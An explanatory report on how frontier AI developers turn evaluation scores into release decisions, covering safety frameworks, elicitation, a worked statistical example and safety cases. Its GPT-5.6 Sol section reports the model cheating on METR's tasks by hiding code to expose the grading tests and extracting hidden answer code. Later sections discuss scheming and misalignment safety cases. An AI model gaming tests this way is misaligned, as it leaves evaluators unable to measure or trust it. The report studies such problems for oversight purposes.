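# How evaluation results enter release decisions for frontier AI models, and what records show it

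## What is tested, what is decided and who takes part

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Before a developer releases one, its staff test whether the model could help somebody build a biological weapon, break into computer systems or automate AI research, and whether it behaves reliably. The developer then decides what to do with the model, and since 2023 a growing number of developers have promised in writing that the test results will factor into that decision. Outsiders have to rely on documents to check this promise, because developers make the decision internally.

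The usual definition of the frontier is relative. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) covers highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a model can drop out of the category without changing.

### What capability evaluations measure

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. The evaluations that matter for release mostly concern three threats: help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and automated AI research at the level of a human expert. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists these three as the most common in company policies. Many developers widen the biological threat to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Automated research is on the list because a model that does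 AI researchers' work could speed up the arrival of more dangerous models.

Testers can't let someone attempt a real attack, so they measure stand-ins. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the main approaches in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). In a relative assessment, testers compare the new model with an older one that the developer already judged safe enough to release. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, they infer that it adds no danger. In a bottleneck assessment, they look for one skill that experts think an attacker needs in order to succeed, such as laboratory technique. In a threat simulation, novices attempt a series of steps resembling part of an attack, some with the model and some without, and testers compare how often each group succeeds. Studies with human participants take longer than automated benchmarks, which often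 give only partial insight, but they come closer to the real threat.

A score also depends on how hard the testers tried. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. In the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) promised to test model versions specially trained for the misuse in question, without safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet newer laws, treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model may later prove able to do. Testers also work on a snapshot, one saved version of the model, which may differ from the version the company releases.

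Developers disagree on how much harm counts as severe. In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe. OpenAI's newer document includes the risk of a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A test may therefore seem irrelevant under Anthropic's definition but be essential under OpenAI's.

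### Ability and behaviour

Researchers distinguish what a model can do from what it tends to do. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) defines a capability as something a model would usually succeed at if it tried, and propensities as the model's behavioural tendencies. For example, a model may be able to tell someone how to make a bioweapon but still not do it.

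Models with similar capabilities can differ in their tendency to cause harm. In *VirtualCrime* (2026), a study in which models act as attackers in a simulation, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out their individual moves about equally well but differed widely in their tendency to do excessive harm. Both refused at high rates when the researchers questioned them afterwards under a stronger framing, so the refusals did not show which model was more prone to excessive harm. *PropensityBench* (2025) tested what models would do if they had dangerous tools, and found that general capability was largely unrelated to safe behaviour under pressure. Many models avoided risky actions only when the signs of harm were explicit.

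Tests of behaviour are less mature than tests of ability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) attributes this to the lack of a formal model for tendencies comparable to the one testers use for ability and task difficulty, and proposes one. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls for tests of ability to find dangerous abilities and tests of behaviour to estimate how likely a system is to use them. It warns that the tests of mid-2025 could not in general rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. A high score on a test of ability shows that the ability exists, but a low score is weaker evidence because the testers may have failed to bring the ability out.

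In a release decision, developers use ability tests to judge whether the model needs safeguards, which are measures that lower risk, such as refusal training, usage filters, limits on access or protection of the model's files against theft. Behaviour tests provide some evidence of whether the model will refuse, obey or deceive once people use it. Most company policies tie their decisions to ability.

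### How safety frameworks arose

A safety framework is a developer's published policy that links test results to safeguards and decisions. Its central element is the capability threshold, a predefined level of ability at which the developer says stronger safeguards are needed. One of OpenAI's thresholds is the ability to give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat.

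The idea came from METR, then called ARC Evals, which Anthropic (2023) credited when it announced its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Anthropic placed its models of the time at level 2. For level 3, it promised not to deploy a model that showed any meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse when tested by expert red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its faults). It had not yet defined level 4. The policy implied a pause in training if the models' capabilities advanced faster than the safety measures.

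In *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, the UK government took up the approach as "responsible capability scaling" and asked developers to set thresholds and safeguards in advance and be ready to pause. OpenAI's beta framework followed on 18 December 2023. OpenAI staff would grade each model from "low" to "critical" in four categories (cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and autonomy), once without safeguards and once with them to measure the residual risk. OpenAI would deploy only models with a residual grade of "medium" or below, and would develop further only those at "high" or below.

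In May 2024, around the AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies accepted a common version of these promises. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, to assess whether their models had crossed them, and not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep the risk below those thresholds. They also agreed to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Four more companies joined later. By December 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Nine contained capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development.

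Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%; Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The criteria are demanding for a young field, and the scores cover what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. Stelling and colleagues also found that the commitments are often so vague, with phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", that a reader can neither predict a company's decision nor establish later whether it kept its word. Several companies also consider marginal risk, the risk a model adds to that already posed by other available models. Stelling and colleagues warn that this could lower standards across the industry.

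### The decisions open to a developer

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find that companies use thresholds in two ways. Some treat a threshold as a tripwire, so that crossing it means "do not release" or "stop development". Others, Anthropic and OpenAI among them, treat thresholds as a ladder on which each rung calls for stronger safeguards. On the ladder, a worrying result usually changes the terms of release and need not prevent it. The options are these:

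- Continue training. In OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, of 28 September 2026, the company argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).
- Deploy internally, which means that the developer's own staff and systems use the model before or without a public release. The most advanced systems often go through this stage first, and Ziosi and colleagues note that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on it.
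- Release to selected users, such as vetted security researchers.
- Release with certain abilities blocked, for instance by a filter that stops answers about dangerous pathogens.
- Release generally.
- Withhold the model.
- Withdraw a model after release. This works while the developer hosts the model itself. Once it has published the model's files, it cannot call back the copies.

A company can restrict a release by giving access only to selected users, by blocking some of the model's abilities, or by doing both. One model may also go through several of these decisions in a year, each based on different evidence, so a sound decision to let staff use it in March does not justify selling access to it in June.

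### From score to revision

People make several judgements between a test result and a release, and each should be recorded in writing. The risk management standards that Ziosi and colleagues review require organisations to record the results of a risk assessment, communicate them and have the right people review them. For a frontier model, these requirements give the following sequence of steps.

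| Step | What happens | Document it should leave |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Testers run an evaluation on a snapshot | Test report with the snapshot, the elicitation and the result |
| Threshold finding | The developer concludes that the model has reached a threshold, has not reached it, or that it cannot rule this out | Dated finding with the evidence on both sides |
| Risk argument | The developer argues that the residual risk is acceptable | Safety case or shorter written justification |
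| Recommendation | A safety group advises for or against, with conditions | Memo to the decision-makers, including any dissent |
| Approval | Someone with authority decides | Signed decision with reasons and conditions |
| Publication | The developer tells the public what it found and did | System card or periodic risk report |
| Revision | New evidence leads the developer to reconsider | Dated amendment or new finding |

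Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI sets indicator levels in advance. These are test scores that it treats as signs that a model may have reached a threshold. A score below the level can help rule out that the model has reached the threshold. If the score is above the level, OpenAI weighs further evidence, such as expert red-teaming, before making what it calls a holistic judgement. If it accepts the residual risk, it records its reasons and foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer hold.

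The fullest form of such a justification is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power have long relied on safety cases. Ziosi and colleagues doubt that the method suits AI well, because AI's risks are hard to list and a safety case cannot rule out a danger that nobody thought of.

Developers usually publish a system card, which some call a model card, when they release a model. It describes the model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic also publishes a periodic Risk Report on all the models its policy covers. The EU's code of practice calls for developers to send the regulator a Model Report, which must include their reasons for proceeding.

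The steps can loop. If the risk is too high, the developer adds safeguards and assesses the model again.

Inside the company, testers evaluate the model, advisers make recommendations, executives decide whether to release it, and the board oversees them. The Frontier Model Forum advises keeping the testers separate from the team that builds the model. Biologists and security specialists help design tests and interpret the results. Government institutes and private evaluators also run their own tests. OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* in November 2026 as outside assessors who would work within the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they are allowed to see model snapshots, source code and training data as their work requires.

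### Evidence of a test and evidence of a reason

A record can show that a developer ran a test without showing that the result affected the release decision. Suppose a company sets 60% on a test of virology troubleshooting as its indicator level, and a snapshot of the model scores 71%. The company releases the model with a filter on biology questions, and the system card reports both the score and the filter. The card is good evidence that the company ran the test, but it doesn't show whether the score influenced the decision to add the filter, which the company may have planned months earlier for every model it sells.

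Now suppose a memo survives from the week between the test and the release. In it, the safety group makes the filter a condition of release because the score passed 60%, and says it would not have required a filter if the score had been below that level. The memo is a decision record, a dated document that shows what the company decided about a model, who decided, on what evidence and for what reasons. It also supports a claim of faithful use, which means that a materially different result would have changed the decision, for the reasons the company stated.

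If the snapshot had scored 40% and been released without a filter, the published papers would be the same whether the executives had studied the result or never read it. Only the internal papers could show which had happened, and those rarely leave the company. OpenAI's 2023 beta framework provided for documented reports and decisions that the board and, with redactions, the staff could see, but it did not provide for the public to see them.

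## How a test score becomes a finding about a capability threshold

A capability threshold describes harm that a model could help someone do. A test score only counts the tasks the model solved, so developers take several steps to connect the two. They describe a threat, choose tasks that stand in for it, set an indicator level, run the test, allow for chance and for their own weak elicitation, and ask experts to weigh the result with everything else they know. There is no settled method for that last judgement. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, lists how to determine that a model has crossed a threshold among the questions still open.

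### From a threat to a set of tasks

In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) advise designers to start from the decision that a test will inform. In their running example, an official must decide whether to allow developers to deploy a model that might help programmers with no security training attack critical infrastructure. The official worries only about insiders, people who already work at the sites. Insiders can already program and know the site, so a model that helps with programming or scouting the target adds little danger. They lack the skill to move from one computer to the next inside the network (lateral movement). The designers therefore test the model for that skill, and they might set the threshold at code that spreads through the network with a high probability of escaping standard security software.

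If the official had worried about outsiders, scouting would have mattered too, and the same model might have received a different finding. Gekker and colleagues want experts to agree on what counts as crossing the threshold while they design the test, not after the results are in, when everyone involved knows which interpretation would allow the release.

The tasks are only proxies for the threat, and good ones are hard to make. The ability a task measures depends partly on how the test is set up. Suppose testers give a model some code with a hidden flaw and ask it to find and exploit the flaw. The model may remember the answer if the flaw appeared in its training data, or look it up online if it didn't. If the testers cut off internet access, the test no longer resembles a real attack, because real attackers can go online.

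Experts can also pick the wrong bottleneck. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that is poor at thinking up new biological threats but helps an attacker in a way that nobody tested. An attacker might also combine two models that would each fail the test alone, one good at ideas and the other at carrying them out.

### What a score above or below the indicator level shows

Developers often base an indicator level on the performance of human experts. The Frontier Model Forum notes that if novices using the model perform far below expert level on the key technical tasks, developers can take this as evidence that the bottleneck is still in place. This inference is sound only if the danger stays acceptable until novices approach expert ability.

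A capability threshold usually describes a larger ability than the test measures, so a high score is weaker evidence that a model has reached the threshold than a low score is that it hasn't. Suppose that any model able to guide a novice through making a virus could also answer most questions about failed virology experiments. A model that can't answer those questions then can't guide the novice. But a model that can answer them may still be unable to guide the novice. Many virologists could answer the questions and still be unable to make a weapon, because that also takes planning, materials and months of work without a serious mistake.

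Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 calls tests of this kind rule-out evaluations, and they make up most of the company's tests for dangerous capabilities. When a model passes one, Anthropic concludes only that the test can no longer rule the capability out. The company also runs some rule-in evaluations, which are harder and require consistent success on tasks that would themselves be worrying. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, make the finding on all the evidence, so even a rule-in result doesn't decide it automatically.

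### Why one round of elicitation gives a lower bound

A model may fail a task only because it had a poor prompt, the wrong tools or too few attempts. Further effort can only add to the list of tasks it has solved at least once, so OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's capability.

A test can miss a large part of a model's capability if it uses a weaker scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and manages its work. When Anthropic's staff ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex on a benchmark of command-line tasks, it scored 57.5% with one scaffold and 64.7% with OpenAI's own. On one AI research task, Anthropic found that an experimental scaffold more than doubled the performance of Claude Opus 4.6. The LessWrong essay *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* puts the result at a 427-fold speed-up, against a threshold of 100-fold for that task.

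Developers have missed even simple techniques for measuring what a model can do. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had run some earlier tests without letting the model reason step by step, or without taking the best of several attempts. It judged that it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated the models.

Developers can test versions of a model without refusal training so that they don't mistake a refusal for inability. Anthropic tested several such snapshots of Opus 4.6 along with the ordinary ones, and for its automated biology tests it reported the highest score from any snapshot. Its slower tests with human participants used an earlier snapshot, and the company used the automated scores to argue that this snapshot was about as capable as the released model. The Frontier Model Forum had warned in 2025 that methods for applying one snapshot's results to another were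 not yet reliable.

The other remedy is an elicitation allowance, a margin that testers add to the score to account for capability that better techniques might reveal. Its size depends on which attackers are the concern. The Frontier Model Forum suggests matching the testers' effort to what a realistic attacker would invest, and using earlier models to estimate the likely gain when the new model is only a modest improvement. Since outsiders often find better techniques soon after a release, it also suggests leaving room for those techniques or giving the result an expiry date.

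### A worked example

In this invented case, a developer fears the insider described above and builds 40 tasks in which the model must spread through a simulated network. The developer sets the indicator level at 50%, the average score of professional security testers given the same time. A snapshot of the model then solves 12 of the 40 tasks, or 30%.

Forty tasks are a small sample, and another 40 of the same kind might have given a different score. A 95% Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty for a proportion, has its centre and half-width at:

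centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

With a score p of 0.30 on n = 40 tasks and z = 1.96, the interval has a centre of 0.318 and a half-width of 0.137, so it runs from about 18% to 45%. The upper end is below 50%, so the model appears not to have reached the threshold.

The testers then account for elicitation. After the developer released its previous model, outsiders with better tools beat the developer's score on this test by 10 points. The testers allow for the same gain here, which raises the upper bound from about 45% to about 55%, so they can no longer rule out the threshold. Adding four solved tasks and recomputing the interval gives the same upper bound. Their best guess is still only 40%, well short of the indicator level, so "cannot rule out" describes the testers' uncertainty and doesn't mean that the model has probably reached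 the threshold.

The finding depends heavily on choices that the 30% figure doesn't show. The model could have solved up to 13 tasks and stayed clear of the indicator level without the allowance, but only nine with it. If the model had solved 120 of 400 tasks, the interval would have narrowed to between 26% and 35%, and the result would have ruled out the threshold even with the allowance. The interval accounts only for chance in which tasks the testers chose. It doesn't account for tasks that represent the threat badly, and running the same 40 tasks again wouldn't fix that.

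Experts now have to judge whether the model meets the threshold. Suppose security specialists spend two weeks with the model and find that it gets lost in any network of more than a dozen machines. They might reasonably conclude that it falls short despite the 55% score. If they also find that it does better when a human corrects it, they might instead conclude that it meets the threshold. Either way, a later reader needs to know what they saw, because the finding rests on their judgement rather than on the score alone.

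To repeat the reasoning, the reader would need these entries in the record:

| Entry | In the invented case | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat and threshold | An untrained insider spreads through a site's network undetected | To judge whether the tasks fit the threat |
| Test version and scoring rules | 40 network tasks, second version; runs that break the rules count as failures | To compare the score with those of other models |
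| Snapshot | Release candidate with refusal training removed | To see how close the tested model is to the released one |
| Indicator level, its date and basis | 50%, set four months before the test from professionals' scores | To check that the level came before the score |
| Count | 12 of 40 | To compute the interval |
| Interval and method | 18% to 45%, 95% Wilson | To check the allowance for chance |
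| Elicitation | Tools, prompts, attempts per task and staff hours | To judge how hard the testers tried |
| Elicitation allowance and basis | 10 points, from the previous model's later gain | To repeat the step that changed the finding |
| Other evidence | Two weeks of work by security specialists | To see why the experts kept or overrode the result |
| Finding and expiry date | Cannot rule out; test again in six months | To know what the developer concluded and for how long |

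Changing the tasks in a test can change a model's score even when the model stays the same. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a change in the set of tasks raised the time-horizon estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. A developer that compared a new model's score on one version of the test with an old model's score on the other could wrongly conclude that capability had or had not improved.

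### OpenAI's rule for thresholds it cannot rule out

In its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, OpenAI commits to much of this sequence, from preset indicator levels to a "holistic judgment" that also considers how sound the tests were. It applies safety margins when deciding whether to accept the residual risk. The company says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Under that rule, the model that solved 12 of 40 tasks would count as having crossed the threshold, which can be enough to restrict a release.

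The rule gives developers a reason to test carefully. A developer with small or careless tests gets wide intervals and large allowances, so it has to add safeguards that a better test might have shown to be unnecessary. If developers instead presumed that a model was below the threshold until proven otherwise, careless testing would make release easier. The rule will also restrict some harmless models. Gekker and colleagues warn that overly strict tests can hold back useful models and lose their credibility by the time a real danger appears.

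It is less clear how firmly the rule binds OpenAI. The company describes it as something it has done "out of an abundance of caution", as an example of a safety margin, and doesn't promise to do it every time. Where it sets out the rule, it gives no figures for the preset levels or the margins. Holistic judgement can also lead either way, so OpenAI may judge a model to be below the threshold even if it scores above the indicator level. An outsider with only the framework could not predict what OpenAI would find for the model in the example.

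Some risks have no firm threshold to apply the rule to. OpenAI has set no levels for harmful manipulation, which it thinks monitoring after release may handle better than testing before release. Its levels for loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model, are exploratory except for those on AI that improves itself.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the limits of benchmarks

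When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it found that the model had not crossed its AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to fully automate the job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. But the benchmarks could no longer support that finding, because the model had roughly reached the indicator levels, the scores Anthropic had set in advance for ruling the threshold out.

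Anthropic turned to its staff's impressions of how the model handled long and complex work, and to a survey of 16 employees. It reported that none of the 16 believed the model could do the whole job with the scaffolding available then or soon after, though some thought that powerful enough scaffolding would already bring it close. On its policy page on 10 February, Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out the threshold now required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

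Anthropic's Risk Report of the same month relied on the same survey, and METR examined it with access to the questions and some unpublished material. The problems it describes in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) are serious:

- On the most important question, whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months given modest improvements in tools, the lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who thought the chance was 45% and someone who thought it was zero would have ticked the same box.
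- Five of the 16 first gave a higher answer. Anthropic staff followed up with those five and not with the others. METR had no reason to think that the staff had pressed them hard, but it had seen only summaries of the exchanges.
- One of the five never directly answered that the model fell short of the threshold.
- The survey's title named the threshold at stake, and a heading asked about capabilities that "we don't expect to see", which may have nudged people towards low answers.

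METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied mainly on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. With only the evidence in the original Risk Report, METR would probably have disagreed. Anthropic couldn't have known in February how those months would turn out, so its conclusion was poorly supported at the time of the release, even though it later proved sound.

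METR also objects to the threshold itself. AI progress could speed up enormously if models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, while people only chose what to study. The researcher's job would not be fully automated in that case, so even a correct finding that the model is below AI R&D-4 would not rule out that danger.

Anthropic had partly protected itself against a mistaken finding. Its policy required a model that crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold to have a particular standard of security, which Opus 4.6 already had, and a written case that the risks from a model pursuing its own goals were acceptable. Anthropic had promised to write reports to that standard for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 within days of the release. It therefore did what the policy required for a model over the threshold, while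 recording that Opus 4.6 had not reached it. OpenAI's rule would have led to much the same safeguards, but the recorded finding would have been that the model had reached the threshold. Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy, including this threshold.

The biological finding for Opus 4.6 was uncertain for a different reason. The threshold was substantial help to a state weapons programme with moderate resources. Automated tests were again no longer informative, so Anthropic relied on expert red-teamers and trials with human participants. In one trial, people with the model did about twice as well on creative biology tasks as people without it, but experts didn't broadly judge any single plan to be highly creative or likely to succeed. Anthropic found that the model was below the threshold, but acknowledged substantial uncertainty because it had a limited understanding of who the attackers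 would be and which abilities they would need. Better tests alone would not remove that uncertainty, because it comes from the threat scenario on which the tests are based.

Anthropic's policy set no formal threshold for cyberattacks. Opus 4.6 solved almost every task in Cybench, a set of security challenges, when given 30 attempts at each, but Anthropic had no formal threshold to judge that result against.

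The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with releasing the model with the safeguards it had, but wrote that Anthropic's process was breaking down and might not get the next major model right. METR's review supports the release decision and gives good reason to worry about the process.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

Judgement also enters earlier, when testers decide what counts as solving a task. In June 2026, METR (2026) used its software tasks to evaluate OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, there were more than 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day. METR uses the results to estimate a 50% time horizon, which is the length, in human working time, of tasks the model completes half the time.

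GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same basic scaffold. In one case it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would mark its work. In another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimate then depended on what METR did with such runs:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | What the treatment assumes |
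|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual practice | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model could not have solved the task honestly |
| Discard them | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The remaining tasks are a fair sample |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given | Cheating takes as much ability as solving the task |

None of these assumptions is safe. A model that takes a shortcut might or might not have been able to complete the task without it. When METR discarded the runs, it had no data left for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a very capable model, so the upper end of the interval rose to more than five years of full-time human work. The highest estimate is far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring how much work a model can do honestly. But it is the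 least cautious of the three assumptions for ruling out that a model has reached a threshold, because it gives the lowest score and treats getting around a test's rules as a failure, when that ability could itself matter.

METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement, the highest in OpenAI's policy. METR based this conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both suggested that the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing ones.

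This is a reasonable way to judge a model that looks like a modest step forward, but it would be poor at detecting a sudden leap, because a trend only shows what to expect if nothing unusual has happened. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR could rely on the measurement itself, because even the upper end of its interval (75 to 350 minutes) was under six hours. METR called the model a low-risk incremental improvement.

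METR takes no payment for such work, but it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to review and approve the published text. METR understood the review as a check for confidential information and changed none of its conclusions as a result. OpenAI could still have legally blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR cautioned readers against treating its evaluation as formal oversight that the public can rely on.

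## How the finding becomes a written argument that the risk is acceptable

A threshold finding describes what a model may be able to do. Whether the developer can safely release the model also depends on who might misuse it, how well the safeguards work and how much risk the developer will accept. The developer has to explain its judgment on these points in writing before anyone signs off on the release, and the EU's code of practice also calls for this explanation.

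### From ability to residual risk

Ziosi and colleagues describe the order that general risk management standards prescribe for this work. An organisation first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then identifies how harm could arise, estimates how likely and severe it would be, and compares the estimate with the limit. If the estimate exceeds the limit, it adds safeguards. The order matters because a developer that chooses its limit after seeing the estimate can make almost any risk look acceptable.

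The invented model solved 12 of 40 network tasks, and the developer could not rule out that it had reached the threshold. The threat model, a description of who might cause harm and how, is that an insider without security training tries to spread through a site's network. If 20 such people try each year, and the model without safeguards would raise each one's chance of success by 5 percentage points, it would add one successful attack a year on average.

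The developer adds a filter that stops 95% of requests for this kind of help in tests. That sounds strong, but an insider can try again. If the attempts are independent, the chance of getting past the filter at least once in k attempts is 1 − 0.95^k, which reaches 51% after 14 attempts. The developer therefore closes an account after three blocked requests, which reduces the chance to 14%. The residual risk is then:

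added attacks per year = people who try × chance of getting past the safeguards × added chance of success = 20 × 0.14 × 0.05 = 0.14

This is about one added attack every seven years. If the developer decided beforehand to accept at most one every ten years, the model isn't ready. Closing accounts after a single blocked request would lower the rate to 0.05 a year, or one added attack every 20 years, which meets the limit. But that rule would also lock out honest network administrators whenever the filter blocked one of their requests by mistake.

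No developer knows these numbers so precisely, but the formula shows where the test result enters the argument. The network test affects only the last factor, the added chance of success. If the model were twice as helpful to an attacker, the stricter rule would still just meet the limit, so the developer could get a much worse result and make the same decision.

Helping the administrators is one of the model's benefits, and standards differ on how to count benefits. Ziosi and colleagues contrast ISO 31000, a general standard that includes opportunities in its definition of risk, with ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers only harm. They give priority to Guide 51 for frontier AI. Under ISO 31000, a developer can more easily weigh a model's usefulness against its dangers in a single assessment, but the people who gain from a model are often not the people it endangers.

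The argument also needs to state when it would stop applying. In the invented case, the conditions might be a published way to bypass the filter, better tools for attackers, or a new product that gives access to the model without the filter. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and METR (2025) reviewed it. Anthropic argued that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It also argued that this assessment would apply to future models within a specified scope, so a model outside that scope would need a new argument.

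### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A safety case makes this reasoning explicit enough for someone else to attack. It has four parts:

- The claim states what is safe, for whom and for how long. For the invented model, the claim might be that selling access with the filter on will add no more than one successful insider attack every ten years, until the next test in six months.
- The argument links the evidence to the claim. Here it is that an insider needs the model's help to move through the network, and that the filter and the account rule will usually prevent the insider from getting it.
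- The evidence consists of the network test, the filter test and whatever supports the estimate of 20 attempts a year.
- A defeater is a doubt that would undo a claim if it proved true. An insider might open new accounts, for example, or split a request into pieces that each look harmless.

Some defeaters show that a claim is false, while others show only that the evidence doesn't support it. A developer can answer the second kind with better evidence, without changing the model.

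Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases, requires its users to look for defeaters, or reasons to doubt the argument, until no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. Few arguments about frontier models are likely to meet that high standard soon, but the search is useful even when some doubts remain.

### The safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Six outside reviewers used Assurance 2.0 to examine a safety case that Google DeepMind published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they describe the work in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (27 April 2026). Each reviewer spent about a day a week on it for three months, which came to roughly four person-months for the group. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft, but otherwise had little contact with the reviewers.

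DeepMind wanted to show that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. It argued that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and of the setting it operates in. It then argued from tests that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of the two. If H stands for the ability to cause severe harm this way, S for stealth and A for awareness, the argument runs:

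H → (S and A)

not S, or not A

therefore not H

The argument is valid in this simple form, so a critic has to dispute a premise. The tests provide evidence only about the second line. A model could fail every stealth test and still be dangerous if severe harm requires less stealth than the tests do.

The reviewers cited two accidents to challenge the first line. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. In both cases a single change got past ordinary controls without any skilled deception.

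The CrowdStrike case is a better counter-example than Knight Capital, whose loss falls short of the reviewers' own definition of severe harm. That definition starts at $1 billion, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. A saboteur would also need some stealth to make a harmful change look innocent, and the accidents don't show how little stealth would be enough. But they do count against DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind said that threat modelling and examples supported this premise, but the reviewers found only a short comparison with human employees.

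The reviewers also found the scope of the claim unclear. DeepMind had not defined severe harm in the safety case, so the reviewers had to supply a definition. The case covered "internal deployment", and they could not tell whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. They also wanted DeepMind to say what observations would invalidate the case. Developers deliberately improve some of the abilities that underlie situational awareness and stealth because those abilities make a model more useful, so an argument from inability weakens as models improve.

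The reviewers also read DeepMind's safety framework and the model card, but still could not tell whether the company had used the safety case in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had meant it only as exploratory research. This is the most important finding for a release decision, because if the safety case was only research, even a flawless one would not show why DeepMind released the model.

The reviewers nevertheless praised DeepMind for publishing its tests and for making its argument more explicit than most public justifications. They could find these faults because DeepMind had published enough for them to check.

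### Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published on 14 August 2026, applies similar reasoning to a whole company's models. The 186-page document covers the period to 15 July and rates four dangers: misalignment, automated research, known chemical and biological weapons, and novel chemical and biological weapons. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The misalignment section mainly covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. Anthropic had no plans to ship Model 2, so much of the argument concerns use inside the company.

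For misalignment, Anthropic makes eight numbered claims and attaches a word of confidence to each:

| Claim | Subject | Anthropic's word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The models have strong abilities to act covertly | Unlikely |
| 2 | Expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic knows about | Low |
| 3 | The models have severe misalignment that Anthropic has missed and that is pervasive | Very unlikely |
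| 4 | Expected harm from severe misalignment that Anthropic has missed and that appears only in some contexts | Low |
| 5 | Safeguards would mitigate a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely |
| 6 | Safeguards would mitigate a catastrophe from unknown, pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely |
| 7 | Anthropic's threat modelling | Sufficient |
| 8 | Risk from misalignment that somebody engineered on purpose | Low |

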